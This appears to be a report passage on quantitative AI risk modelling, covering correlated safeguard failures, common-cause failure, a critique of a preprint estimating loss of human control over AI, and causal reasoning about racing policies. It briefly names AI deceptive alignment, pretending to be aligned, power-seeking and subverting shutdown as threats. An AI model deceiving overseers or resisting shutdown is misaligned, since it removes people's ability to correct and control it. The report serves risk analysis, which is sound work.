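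Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets this access. The factor should apply only to the additional harm from AI, because attackers without access can still do what they did before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a type of attack causes $10 million of harm a year without AI and $30 million with it, and that attackers have a 0.5 chance of access. Multiplying the whole $30 million by 0.5 gives $15 million, but the correct average is $20 million, which is the original $10 million plus half of the additional $20 million. Like putting an inhibit gate on racing, multiplying the whole amount treats a contributing condition as a necessary one. A parent node for access avoids this mistake by giving each later quantity one estimate with access and another without. Racing and weak regulation could be parents of the access node,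 since both may affect how much work developers put into safeguards.

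## Does one condition weaken several safeguards at once?

When a race makes both testing and review more likely to fail, multiplying their average failure rates understates the risk. In the running example, using the averages of 0.4 for testing (M) and 0.3 for review (F) gives a probability of harm of 0.012, but the correct value is 0.016.

Suppose half of 100 defective systems were built during a race. Testing misses 40 of the 100 and review would miss 30, so 12 would get past both if the failures were independent. Instead, 16 get past both, 15 from the 50 systems built during a race (50 × 0.6 × 0.5) and one from the other 50 (50 × 0.2 × 0.1).

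### The size of the error

Let r be the probability of a race. Let m₁ and m₀ be the probabilities that testing fails with and without a race, and let f₁ and f₀ be the corresponding probabilities that review fails.

> Probability that both fail: r m₁f₁ + (1 − r) m₀f₀
>
> Product of the averages: [r m₁ + (1 − r) m₀] × [r f₁ + (1 − r) f₀]

We find the gap by multiplying out the second line and subtracting it from the first. The coefficient of m₁f₁ is then r − r², which is r(1 − r), and the coefficient of m₀f₀ is (1 − r) − (1 − r)², which is also r(1 − r). The mixed terms m₁f₀ and m₀f₁ appear only in the second line, so each has coefficient −r(1 − r). The four terms factorise to r(1 − r)(m₁ − m₀)(f₁ − f₀).

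> Gap = r(1 − r) × (m₁ − m₀) × (f₁ − f₀) = 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04

Statisticians call this quantity the covariance of the two failures. Multiplied by the 0.10 probability of a defect, it gives the missing 0.004.

The gap is zero if the condition affects only one of the safeguards, so averaging over such a condition causes no error. The gap is negative if the condition weakens one safeguard and strengthens the other. Suppose a race made reviewers more suspicious, and review failed with probability 0.1 during a race and 0.5 otherwise. The averages would still be 0.4 and 0.3, but the probability of harm would be 0.008, and the analyst who multiplied the averages would overestimate it.

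The factor r(1 − r) is largest when the probability of a race is 50%, but the error as a share of the correct total is largest when that probability is below 50%.

| Probability of racing | Harm from average rates | Correct total | Share of the total omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0258 | 0.0272 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0120 | 0.0160 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0076 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0048 | 30% |
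| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0023 | 7% |

The direction of the error also depends on how the failures combine. If one failed safeguard were enough for harm, the probability that at least one fails would be 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.54, whereas assuming independence would give 0.58. Assuming independence when the safeguards share a condition understates the risk if harm needs every safeguard to fail, and overstates it somewhat if any single failure is enough.

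Engineers know a version of this error that involves averaging over time. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, warn that combining the average probabilities of basic events does not give the average probability of the top event. The analyst has to calculate the top event's probability at each moment and then average the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two backup valves are tested on the same day, and the probability that each is broken then rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 before the next test. Each valve's average is 0.1, and multiplying the two averages gives a probability of 0.01 that both are broken. The correct average is 0.0133, because both valves are least reliable at the same time. The time since the last test has the same role here as racing does in the running example.

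### Repeated events in fault trees

Fault trees can represent this kind of dependence, although people often say they can't. One way is to use the same basic event in several places. The calculation assumes independence only for basic events, which are the events at the bottom of the tree. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, list among the method's limitations that these events are not always independent. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, call the assumption standard and expect the analyst to capture any dependence in the structure of the tree. Brissaud and Oliveira describe basic events as independent "except, of course, for repeated basic events".

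The tree with ordinary and rushed failures already had this structure, with racing (R) under both testing and review. If racing is a basic event with a probability of 0.5 instead of a house event, the tree has six independent basic events, but M and F are not independent because R is below both. Some ways of calculating the answer account for this dependence, and others do not.

| Method of calculation | Probability of harm |
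|---|---|
| Multiply gate by gate | 0.012 |
| Evaluate exactly | 0.016 |
| Add the minimal cut sets | 0.020 |

Working up the tree gate by gate gives the correct 0.4 for M and 0.3 for F. The error occurs at the top gate, where multiplying these figures treats M and F as independent, even though the same race hurried both the testers and the reviewers. Dang and colleagues point out that the gate-by-gate method is fast but works only if no two gates share an input.

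Software can calculate the exact probability of harm by converting the fault tree into a binary decision diagram. At each step the diagram splits on whether one basic event has occurred, and each path ends in either harm or no harm. No two paths can happen together, so the probabilities of the harmful paths can simply be added. If the diagram splits on R first, four harmful paths include a race and have a total probability of 0.015, and the one without a race has a probability of 0.001. This first split does the same job as the event tree's conditioning branch, but the software produces it from a fault tree. According to Dang and colleagues, the diagram can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Its size depends heavily on the order of the events, and finding the best order is a hard computational problem.

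Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets preserves the dependence, since R appears at most once in each set, but the total is again too high, by 25 per cent, because the sets overlap. The error is easy to miss because the total is only 0.020, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise a more accurate method when it exceeds 0.1. An analyst could detect it from their other guideline, that most probabilities should be below 0.1, since none of these six is.

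Even exact evaluation gives a wrong result if the same event has two names. If the race is "R1" under testing and "R2" under review, the software treats them as separate events and returns 0.012. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend agreeing on a naming scheme before building the tree, because changing names afterwards is difficult and likely to introduce errors. The risk of duplicate names is greater for background conditions than for valves, which have serial numbers. One team might write "competitive pressure" and another "accelerated schedule" for the same race.

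Sometimes an analyst knows that two basic events are dependent but can't say why. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025), which extends a method called D2T2, handles such cases by replacing the events' separate probabilities with their joint probability along each path of the decision diagram. For the running example, the analyst could leave out racing and enter 0.16 as the probability that testing and review both fail. The total would be correct, but no one could vary racing in the model.

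### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers have long had a standard way to treat causes they can't list individually. Stamatelatos and colleagues define a common-cause failure as two or more components failing at about the same time because of something the tree does not model explicitly. Their examples include undetected flaws in a shared design, valves installed backwards, and vibration or contamination that damages several parts.

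They illustrate the effect with three redundant components, each with a 0.001 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures instead have a cause that also disables the other two components, the probability of losing all three through that cause alone is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high. The 1 per cent is an example of a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from causes it shares with the others. Analysts estimate beta factors from records of past failures and can apply them without identifying the causes.

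A common-cause event can reproduce the right total in the running example. The analyst adds an event C that defeats both safeguards whenever it occurs, then lowers the safeguards' individual failure probabilities to keep the averages at 0.4 and 0.3.

> C = 0.087; testing fails for other reasons = 0.343; review fails for other reasons = 0.233
>
> Both fail = 0.087 + (0.913 × 0.343 × 0.233) = 0.16

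However, C differs from the race, which has a probability of 0.5 and often leaves both safeguards working. C has a probability of 0.087 and always defeats both, so a regulator cannot estimate the effect of ending the race by setting C to zero. This matters more for a model used to choose policies than for a model of a pump, whose owner mainly wants a realistic failure rate.

The two approaches can be combined. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise leaving a cause out of the common-cause figure if it has its own event in the tree, but keeping a figure for the remaining causes. An analyst who has included racing should therefore ask what else testing and review share. Both might use the same published benchmark, or employ people with the same training who overlook the same kind of defect. The running example assumes that there are no other shared causes. Real safeguards probably have some, in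 which case 0.016 would also be too low.

Fault trees can handle such calculations as well as other methods, even with common-cause events. Brissaud and Oliveira analysed six versions of a safety system, all with common-cause factors of 2 to 10 per cent, using a fault tree, two kinds of state-based model and a set of approximate equations. The four methods gave very similar results, and Brissaud and Oliveira conclude that the choice of method should depend on the effort and aims of the analysis.

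### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections, each intended to be enough by itself. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask to what extent techniques for making AI systems pursue the intended aims would fail together. They start with ten hypothetical techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

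Even moderate dependence is enough to remove most of the benefit. In an invented example, a condition with a probability of 0.1 raises each technique's failure probability to 0.5, and without the condition each fails with a probability of about 0.056. Each technique's overall failure probability is still 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. That is nearly a million times what it would be if the failures were independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe calculated probabilities of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, and say they generally show only that the analyst has missed the likelier ways for the top event to occur.

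Dung and Mai then compare seven real proposals against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the proposals are cheap to add to current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise the training of a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to five of the conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
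- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Most of these are properties of the technology, but another of the seven conditions, a low willingness or ability to pay a "safety tax", is a background condition in the sense used here. The safety tax is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance. Two proposals with a high safety tax are vulnerable to this condition, while the three techniques with a low one are not. The two are Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do. Dung and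 Mai regard these two as promising because they have the fewest failure modes, but expect private developers to avoid the tax for fear of falling behind.

A race could therefore do damage without making any single technique worse, by pushing developers towards techniques that take fewer resources, which tend to fail together, and away from those that might still work when the others fail. A Bayesian network could represent this with an arrow from racing to the choice of techniques, and further parent nodes for shared weaknesses such as early deception. The running example has no such effect, because the developer uses the same two safeguards whether or not there is a race.

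The comparison can help an analyst decide where to look for shared causes, but it does not supply probabilities. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques can share the same failure modes without always failing together. They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and from collusion between systems, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

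### A bow-tie with independent barriers

These issues arise in *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It estimates the probability of losing control by 2070 at 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4. It uses a bow-tie diagram, with six threats to the left of the critical event and six consequences to the right. Each threat has two or three barriers that could prevent loss of control, and each consequence has two or three that could limit the damage.

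The probability of each path on the left is the threat's base probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers. These are the base values from the preprint's input table, with the product for each path.

| Threat | Base | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.60, compute controls 0.40, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
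| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.50, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.60, monitoring 0.50, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of values | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55, monitoring 0.50, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.60, compute controls 0.40 | 2.2% |
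| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

The calculation adds the six paths, treating the threats as mutually exclusive and all the barriers as independent. A simulation then repeats it 1,000 times, drawing each input from a range around its base value.

The inputs are too weak to support 12.8 per cent as an estimate of the real risk. The preprint describes them as coming from experts, but its notes repeatedly state that there is "no direct quote" for a range and that the value is inferred. For example, it infers the failure rate of containment largely from informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a human guard into releasing it. Several of the base probabilities, which should describe the threats before any barrier acts, draw on published estimates of catastrophe or extinction. Those estimates presumably already allow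 for some safeguards, so multiplying by the probabilities of barrier failure would count those safeguards twice. The preprint also cites agreement with expert estimates as support for its result, but most of those estimates were among the sources for its inputs.

Its structure still helps show when independence matters. The calculations below use the base values but are this report's own, not the preprint's.

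#### Barriers that appear under several threats

The unrounded base values add up to 12.4 per cent. The published figure is slightly higher because some of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

Compute controls, which limit the hardware available for training AI, appear under three threats. The calculation treats them as three separate barriers, each with a 0.4 probability of failing. They could at least as plausibly be a single system that either works against all three threats or fails against all three.

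> Compute controls fail everywhere (0.4): total = 21.1%
>
> Compute controls work everywhere (0.6): total = 6.7%
>
> Average: (0.4 × 21.1%) + (0.6 × 6.7%) = 12.4%

The average is still 12.4 per cent, because the paths are added and each contains compute controls only once, so there is no second failure on the same path for the shared state to coincide with. With independent barriers, that figure looks like a moderate risk, but with shared controls the risk is either about half as large or much larger, depending on something that governments could influence.

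The average total does change when a condition weakens several barriers on the same path, as racing might. Racing appears only in the model's notes, where it helps to justify high failure probabilities for kill switches and international enforcement. In an invented example, a race has a probability of 0.5, and every preventive barrier's failure probability is 0.1 higher with a race and 0.1 lower without one, so each barrier's average stays at its published base value. The total is then 20.8 per cent with a race and 6.6 per cent without, and the average total rises from 12.4 to 13.7 per cent.

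#### Governance before and after loss of control

International governance appears on both sides of the bow-tie. On the left, it may prevent power-seeking or misuse from leading to loss of control. On the right, it is one of three barriers against the consequence that covers humanity's extinction and marginalisation. The other two are emergency shutdown and emergency isolation of the system, which have failure probabilities of 0.7 and 0.65.

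The preprint gives governance a failure probability of 0.55 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The independent calculation below uses 0.55 in both places so that the two figures describe the same thing.

> Loss of control (0.1244) × shutdown fails (0.7) × isolation fails (0.65) × governance fails (0.55) = 3.1%

Now suppose that governance is a single state of the world, shared by the power-seeking and misuse paths. The probability of loss of control is then 16.1 per cent if governance fails, because both paths lose a barrier, and zero if it works.

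> Governance fails (0.55) × loss of control given that failure (0.161) × 0.7 × 0.65 = 4.0%

The risk of the worst consequence is therefore almost a third higher. The formula for the gap gives the same difference. Failed governance raises the probability of loss of control by 0.081 and the probability that the later barriers all fail from 0 to 0.455.

> 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.081 × 0.455 = 0.009

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* reports that governance has a fairly small influence, raising or lowering the probability of loss of control by about 5 or 6 per cent of its value. But that test varied only the preventive barriers, on the left side of the diagram, because the paper treats preventive and mitigative controls as independent. The test therefore could not detect the effect of a barrier that appears on both sides.

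Emergency shutdown has a similar problem. Its probability of failure is 0.7 whichever of the six threats caused the loss of control, even though one of those threats is an AI that subverts its kill switches. Shutdown is probably less likely to work against an AI that has already defeated one set of switches. Each probability in an event tree should be conditional on everything before it, so the probability of failure on that path should be higher.

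### Uncertainty about the numbers

Independent sampling hides another kind of dependence, which has a different effect. An analyst may be unsure whether a barrier will work and also unsure of its failure probability. For example, a path might have two barriers, each with a failure probability of about 0.5 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 0.6. As in the preprint, each range has a triangular distribution, with values near the middle more likely than those near the ends.

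| What the two barriers share | Average probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| The same unknown failure probability | 0.2517 |
| The same state, so that both work or both fail | 0.50 |

If two barriers share an unknown failure probability, the average probability that both fail hardly changes. If the true value is 0.6 for one barrier, it is 0.6 for the other, but whether one works still has no influence on whether the other does. If the barriers instead share a state, so that they work or fail together, the average doubles, and it would do so even if everyone knew that the failure probability was exactly 0.5.

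A shared unknown does change the width of the final interval. The simulation drew every input independently, so in a typical run some values were too high, others were too low, and their errors largely cancelled. Independent draws are appropriate only if the errors have separate sources. When several inputs rest on the same data, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend coupled sampling, in which one draw supplies all of them. In the preprint, the three failure probabilities for compute controls come from the same evidence, and many other inputs depend on the same few surveys and reports. If those sources are too pessimistic about AI, many of the inputs will be too high together.

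The ranges in the table allow a rough check. The first row is the published result, and the other rows are again this report's own calculations.

| Sampling | 90 per cent interval for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Every input drawn independently (as published) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| One draw for all six base probabilities, barriers fixed at their base values | 9.6% to 16.4% |
| One draw for every input | 6.4% to 23.5% |

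The last row is an extreme case, since nobody's errors are perfectly aligned across 23 inputs. The second row is more realistic, and its interval is more than twice as wide as the published one even though it leaves out all uncertainty about the barriers. The preprint acknowledges that it may underestimate correlated failures, but it also treats its narrow interval as a sign of robustness, when the interval is narrow largely because the inputs were drawn independently.

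Coupled sampling would widen the interval around the 3.1 per cent but leave its centre almost unchanged, because governance in the model could still fail before the loss of control and work afterwards. Correcting the calculation for governance requires one event or node for the state of governance, used on both sides of the model.

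## Must the model learn from evidence and predict the effect of policy?

If two safeguards share a condition, the failure of one is evidence that the other is weak too. A model that includes the condition can therefore help people revise their view of the industry after an accident or a near miss. Governments may also use it to decide which condition to tackle first, or to predict what a policy would achieve. The devices differ more on these tasks than on estimating the probability of harm.

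### Learning from evidence

In the running example, the probability that there is a race and a release causes harm is 0.015, and the total probability of harm is 0.016. An analyst who learns that a release has caused harm should therefore raise the probability of a race from 0.5 to 0.015/0.016, or about 0.94.

> P(race | harm) = 0.015 / 0.016 = 0.94

Now suppose that nobody has been harmed, but an inspector plants a known defect in a system and the developer's testing misses it.

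> P(race | testing misses the defect) = (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.75
>
> P(review fails | testing misses the defect) = (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.40

After the failed test, the probability that review would fail rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although nobody has examined the reviewers. A regulator could respond by giving them more time before the release. If the regulator already knew there was a race, the probability would be 0.5, and the failed test would not change it, because testing and review have nothing else in common in the example. Analysts can check the model by looking only at releases made during a race. If testing and review still tend to fail on the same systems, they must share another cause.

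The analyst can do this updating by hand with an event tree. Each end state has a racing path and a non-racing path, and the racing path's share of their combined probability is the new probability of a race.

| What happened to the release | Probability that there was a race |
|---|---|
| The system had no defect | 0.50 |
| Testing found the defect | 0.33 |
| Review stopped the release | 0.63 |
| Harm | 0.94 |

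Near misses are therefore informative, but a harmless release is only weak evidence against a race. If the analyst knows only that a release did no harm, the probability of a race falls from 0.50 to 0.49. After ten harmless releases under the same conditions, it is still 0.43.

The method becomes tedious as the number of conditions grows, because the analyst has to find and add up every path that fits the evidence. Bayesian network software does this for any node. An analyst can also add child nodes to the racing node for indirect signs of racing, such as developers bringing launch dates forward, and update on those signs before anyone is harmed.

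A house event has no probability, so there is nothing to update. But harm was 15 times as likely in the run with racing on as in the run with it off, so people with their own estimates can multiply the odds of a race by 15 after an accident. For example, a developer who had put the probability of a race at 0.02 (odds of 1 to 49) should raise it to 0.23 (odds of 15 to 49).

An inhibit gate at the top of the tree does worse, even though its condition has a probability. Observing harm raises the probability of a race to 1, because the gate allows harm only during a race. Observing a failed test leaves that probability unchanged, because the tree treats the race and the failures as independent events.

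### Ranking the conditions

Fault tree analysts rank events with importance measures, which compare the top event's probability when a given event is certain, when it is impossible and when it has its usual probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues define several such measures. These are the results for racing.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum's measure | 0.030 − 0.002 | 0.028 |
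| Risk achievement worth | 0.030 / 0.016 | 1.9 |
| Risk reduction worth | 0.016 / 0.002 | 8 |

Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which the probability of harm changes with the probability of a race. If a policy lowered the probability of a race by 0.1, the probability of harm would fall by 0.0028. Risk achievement worth shows how much more likely harm becomes if a race is certain. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend it for deciding where to concentrate prevention and which events need contingency plans. Risk reduction worth shows how much less likely harm becomes if a race is impossible, which is the most that preventing races could achieve.

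The last two measures depend on how likely a race already is.

| Probability of racing | Birnbaum's measure | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

Ending a race helps a lot if one is almost certainly under way, when planning for one to start is of little use, but preventing a race matters more if one is unlikely. Birnbaum's measure is the same in every row, so an analyst can get it by running the tree with the house event on and off, without estimating the probability of a race. The other two measures need that estimate. With an inhibit gate at the top of the tree, the risk reduction worth would be infinite.

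A fourth measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain the event. In the tree with ordinary and rushed failures, the sets that contain racing add up to 0.018, which is more than the total probability of harm because the sets overlap. The share of harm that would disappear without racing is a safer measure, and here it is 0.014 / 0.016, or 87.5 per cent. This is lower than the 94 per cent of harm that occurs during races, because some of those accidents would have happened anyway.

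Importance measures are more useful for comparing conditions. The four-row table for racing and weak regulation gives these results.

| Condition | Birnbaum's measure | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.028 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Weak regulation | 0.018 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Racing ranks first on every measure, but the reductions from removing each condition cannot be added together. Removing racing alone lowers the probability of harm by 0.0140, and removing weak regulation alone lowers it by 0.0092. These sum to 0.0232, which is more than the total probability of harm, 0.016. Once racing is removed, removing weak regulation as well lowers the probability by only another 0.0004.

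According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, in many past fault trees fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. Importances tended to differ by orders of magnitude, so the ranking rarely depended on precise data. The gap between 8.0 and 2.4 is much smaller, and different guesses about the inputs could reverse the ranking.

### Observing a condition and changing it

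Stamatelatos and colleagues note that, for these measures, the analyst sets an event's probability to 0 or 1 and holds every other probability constant. This matters for policy because other things are not constant in a record of past releases, where releases without a race may differ from the rest in other ways.

Judea Pearl separated two questions that ordinary probability does not distinguish. An ecology paper, *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, calls them "observing" and "doing". The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, but someone who turns it on does not.

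An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable by an outside act. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the formal rule for a Bayesian network. The analyst replaces the variable's table with a fixed value, deletes the arrows into that variable and keeps every other table. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that Pearl called this surgery because it changes nothing else in the system.

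In the running example, racing has no parents, so there is no arrow into it to delete, and the probability of harm is 0.002 whether an analyst observes that there is no race or a government stops one. The two probabilities differ once racing has a cause that also affects a safeguard. The following variant adds national rivalry (C), which makes racing more likely and makes governments reluctant to let reviewers block a release. Racing no longer affects review.

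| Variable | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| C: there is national rivalry | 0.5 |
| R: there is a race | 0.8 with rivalry, 0.2 without |
| D: the system has a defect | 0.10 |
| M: testing would miss a defect | 0.6 with a race, 0.2 without |
| F: review would let a defective system through | 0.5 with rivalry, 0.1 without |

Racing still has an overall probability of 0.5, and the two safeguards still fail with average probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Averaged over whether racing occurs, testing misses a defect with probability 0.52 under rivalry and 0.28 without it.

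> Harm = (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.52 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.28 × 0.1) = 0.0144

When there is no race, the probability of harm is 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.010 under rivalry and 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 without rivalry. The answers to both questions use these two figures, but with different weights.

> No race observed: (0.2 × 0.010) + (0.8 × 0.002) = 0.0036
>
> Race stopped by intervention: (0.5 × 0.010) + (0.5 × 0.002) = 0.0060

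Where no race has started, there is probably no rivalry either, so review tends to be strong. But when a government stops a race, the probability of rivalry stays at 0.5 and review remains as weak as before. Advisers who relied on past releases without a race would predict that the policy reduces harm by 75 per cent, when it would actually reduce harm by 58 per cent.

The difference between observing a variable and setting it can be as large as the whole apparent effect. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example in which two variables copy a common cause exactly and have no influence on each other. Anyone who observes one variable can infer the other with certainty, but setting one does not change the other's probability.

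### Switching a house event off

An analyst can turn off a house event for racing to forecast what would happen if a government ended the race, but only if the other inputs stay as they were. In the variant, the analyst could leave the figure for review at its overall average of 0.3, or could take it from releases in the matching state, which gives 0.18 without a race and 0.42 with one.

| Figure used for review | Racing off | Racing on | Average of the two runs |
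|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the racing state | 0.0036 | 0.0252 | 0.0144 |
| Left at 0.3 | 0.0060 | 0.0180 | 0.0120 |

The first row gives the correct overall probability but the wrong effect of policy, and the second does the reverse. An analyst who uses a matching set of figures for each setting, as in the simplest use of a house event, will get the first row. But leaving an input unchanged is correct only if racing doesn't affect it, and the figure for testing has to change with racing in both rows.

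An event tree that branches only on racing also gives 0.0036. If the tree branches on rivalry first, the analyst can keep the 0.5 for each side, set the probability of a race to zero on both, and get 0.0060.

A network that includes rivalry can answer both questions, but the analyst must choose the right operation for each. Jackson and colleagues suggest exploring "what-if" scenarios by entering states for the nodes. Here, that gives 0.0036 unless the analyst also deletes the arrow from rivalry to racing.

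Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop report that different governance questions may need different models. A model used to judge whether a system has crossed a risk threshold must be clear about the boundary, while one used to compare mitigations must capture the causal pathways accurately. The two rows of the table show such a split, but it arises only because the fault tree leaves out rivalry. Adding rivalry as a common cause would be better than keeping two trees.

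### Policies as decision nodes

Real policies rarely set a condition outright. An analyst can represent them with decision nodes, as Barrett and Baum did for review boards. In the variant with rivalry, some invented policies would have these effects.

| Policy | Variable it acts on | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.0144 |
| A pact that halves the probability of a race | R | 0.0102 |
| A pact that ends the race | R | 0.0060 |
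| Audits that halve the failure rate of review | F | 0.0072 |
| A settlement that ends national rivalry | C | 0.0028 |

The settlement helps most because it makes races rarer and also strengthens review. The comparison assumes that each policy directly affects only the variables its arrows point to, but a pact might drive some development into secret projects that reviewers can't inspect. The analyst can add an arrow from the pact to F and calculate how large this side effect would have to be to outweigh the pact's benefit. Testing misses a defect with probability 0.2 when the race is over, so the pact would do more harm than good only if review failed with probability above 0.72.

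The main dispute can be over which variable a policy's arrow should point to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a theoretical model of competing developers to analyze the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It concludes that the audits can lower risk through safety effort, but that each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. In a network, the accord would therefore have an arrow to safeguards but none to racing. By contrast, a policy under which every developer published its capability findings at once would have an arrow to racing, because the model predicts that all of them would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

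The model holds safety effort fixed while developers choose how much computing power to spend on capability research, so competition adds danger through the pace of research rather than through hurried testing. The nearest equivalent in the running example would be a new arrow from racing to the defect.

### When the arrows are wrong

A sceptic can reply that a Bayesian network supports claims about policy only if its arrows run from cause to effect, and that the probabilities don't guarantee this. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) describes the Bayesian network as a strictly probabilistic tool. Its arrows correspond to causes only if the analyst has drawn the graph so that the calculated effects of interventions match the effects they would have in the real system.

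The original running example shows how much can depend on this. Its data fit three different arrangements of racing, testing and review.

| Arrows | Possible explanation | Harm if the race is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| R → M and R → F | A race hurries both the testers and the reviewers | 0.002 |
| M → R → F | Developers that test badly release early, rivals respond by racing, and the race weakens review | 0.004 |
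| F → R → M | Lenient review tempts developers to race, and the race weakens testing | 0.006 |

With suitable tables, all three networks assign the same probability to every combination of events. In each, the probability of harm is 0.016, harm is 15 times as likely with a race as without one, and a failed test raises the probability of a race to 0.75. But their predictions of the probability of harm if the race were stopped differ by a factor of three. In the second network, for example, stopping the race means deleting the arrow from M to R, so testing keeps its average miss rate of 0.4 and the probability of harm is 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.004.

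Further releases would never settle the matter if analysts recorded only which events occurred. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) states the general result that distinguishing graphs that fit the same observations requires interventions or additional causal information. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) illustrates how much the causal reading adds. With three yes-or-no variables, an analyst can set one variable in six ways and two variables in twelve. Recording the results of all these interventions without causal assumptions would take 30 more numbers.

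Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence unless they also agree about interventions. In the workshop report, Jackson and colleagues similarly count it as a good sign if models with different risk estimates rank interventions in the same order. The three networks show the opposite pattern, with identical risk estimates but different values for the same policy.

The sceptic's reply also applies to the other devices. An analyst who reads the "off" run of a house event as the effect of a policy has assumed the first row of the table without drawing it, whereas the network at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it.

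### Evidence for the arrows

The case for an arrow from racing to weak safeguards is so far mostly theoretical. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that speed is worth more when a company has rivals, so companies in a race are likely to invest less in responsible development. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. The paper suggests this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failures. If so, regulation changes how much racing weakens safeguards, and racing and weak regulation should share a table, as in the version where weak regulation matters most during a race. The paper relies on economic reasoning and this one comparison between industries, and it gives no figures for the table.

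*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can all encourage it. Analysts need to establish how competition affects evaluation and deployment timing in the setting they are studying.

#### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company against one other participant. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything earned in the task, up to a maximum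 of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice. In an exploratory analysis, the rival's behaviour mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. Players who were ahead tended to choose more safely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

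These findings make the arrow from racing to testing more plausible but do not measure the effect. Every pair was competing, so the experiment has no group without a race for comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game, although the word "drives" in their title implies causation. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a defective AI system could harm other people.

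The experiment also suggests a difficulty for the Bayesian network, which cannot contain loops. If each company responds to the other's last move, the influence runs in a loop, so an analyst would need separate nodes for each company in each period.

#### Records of real developers

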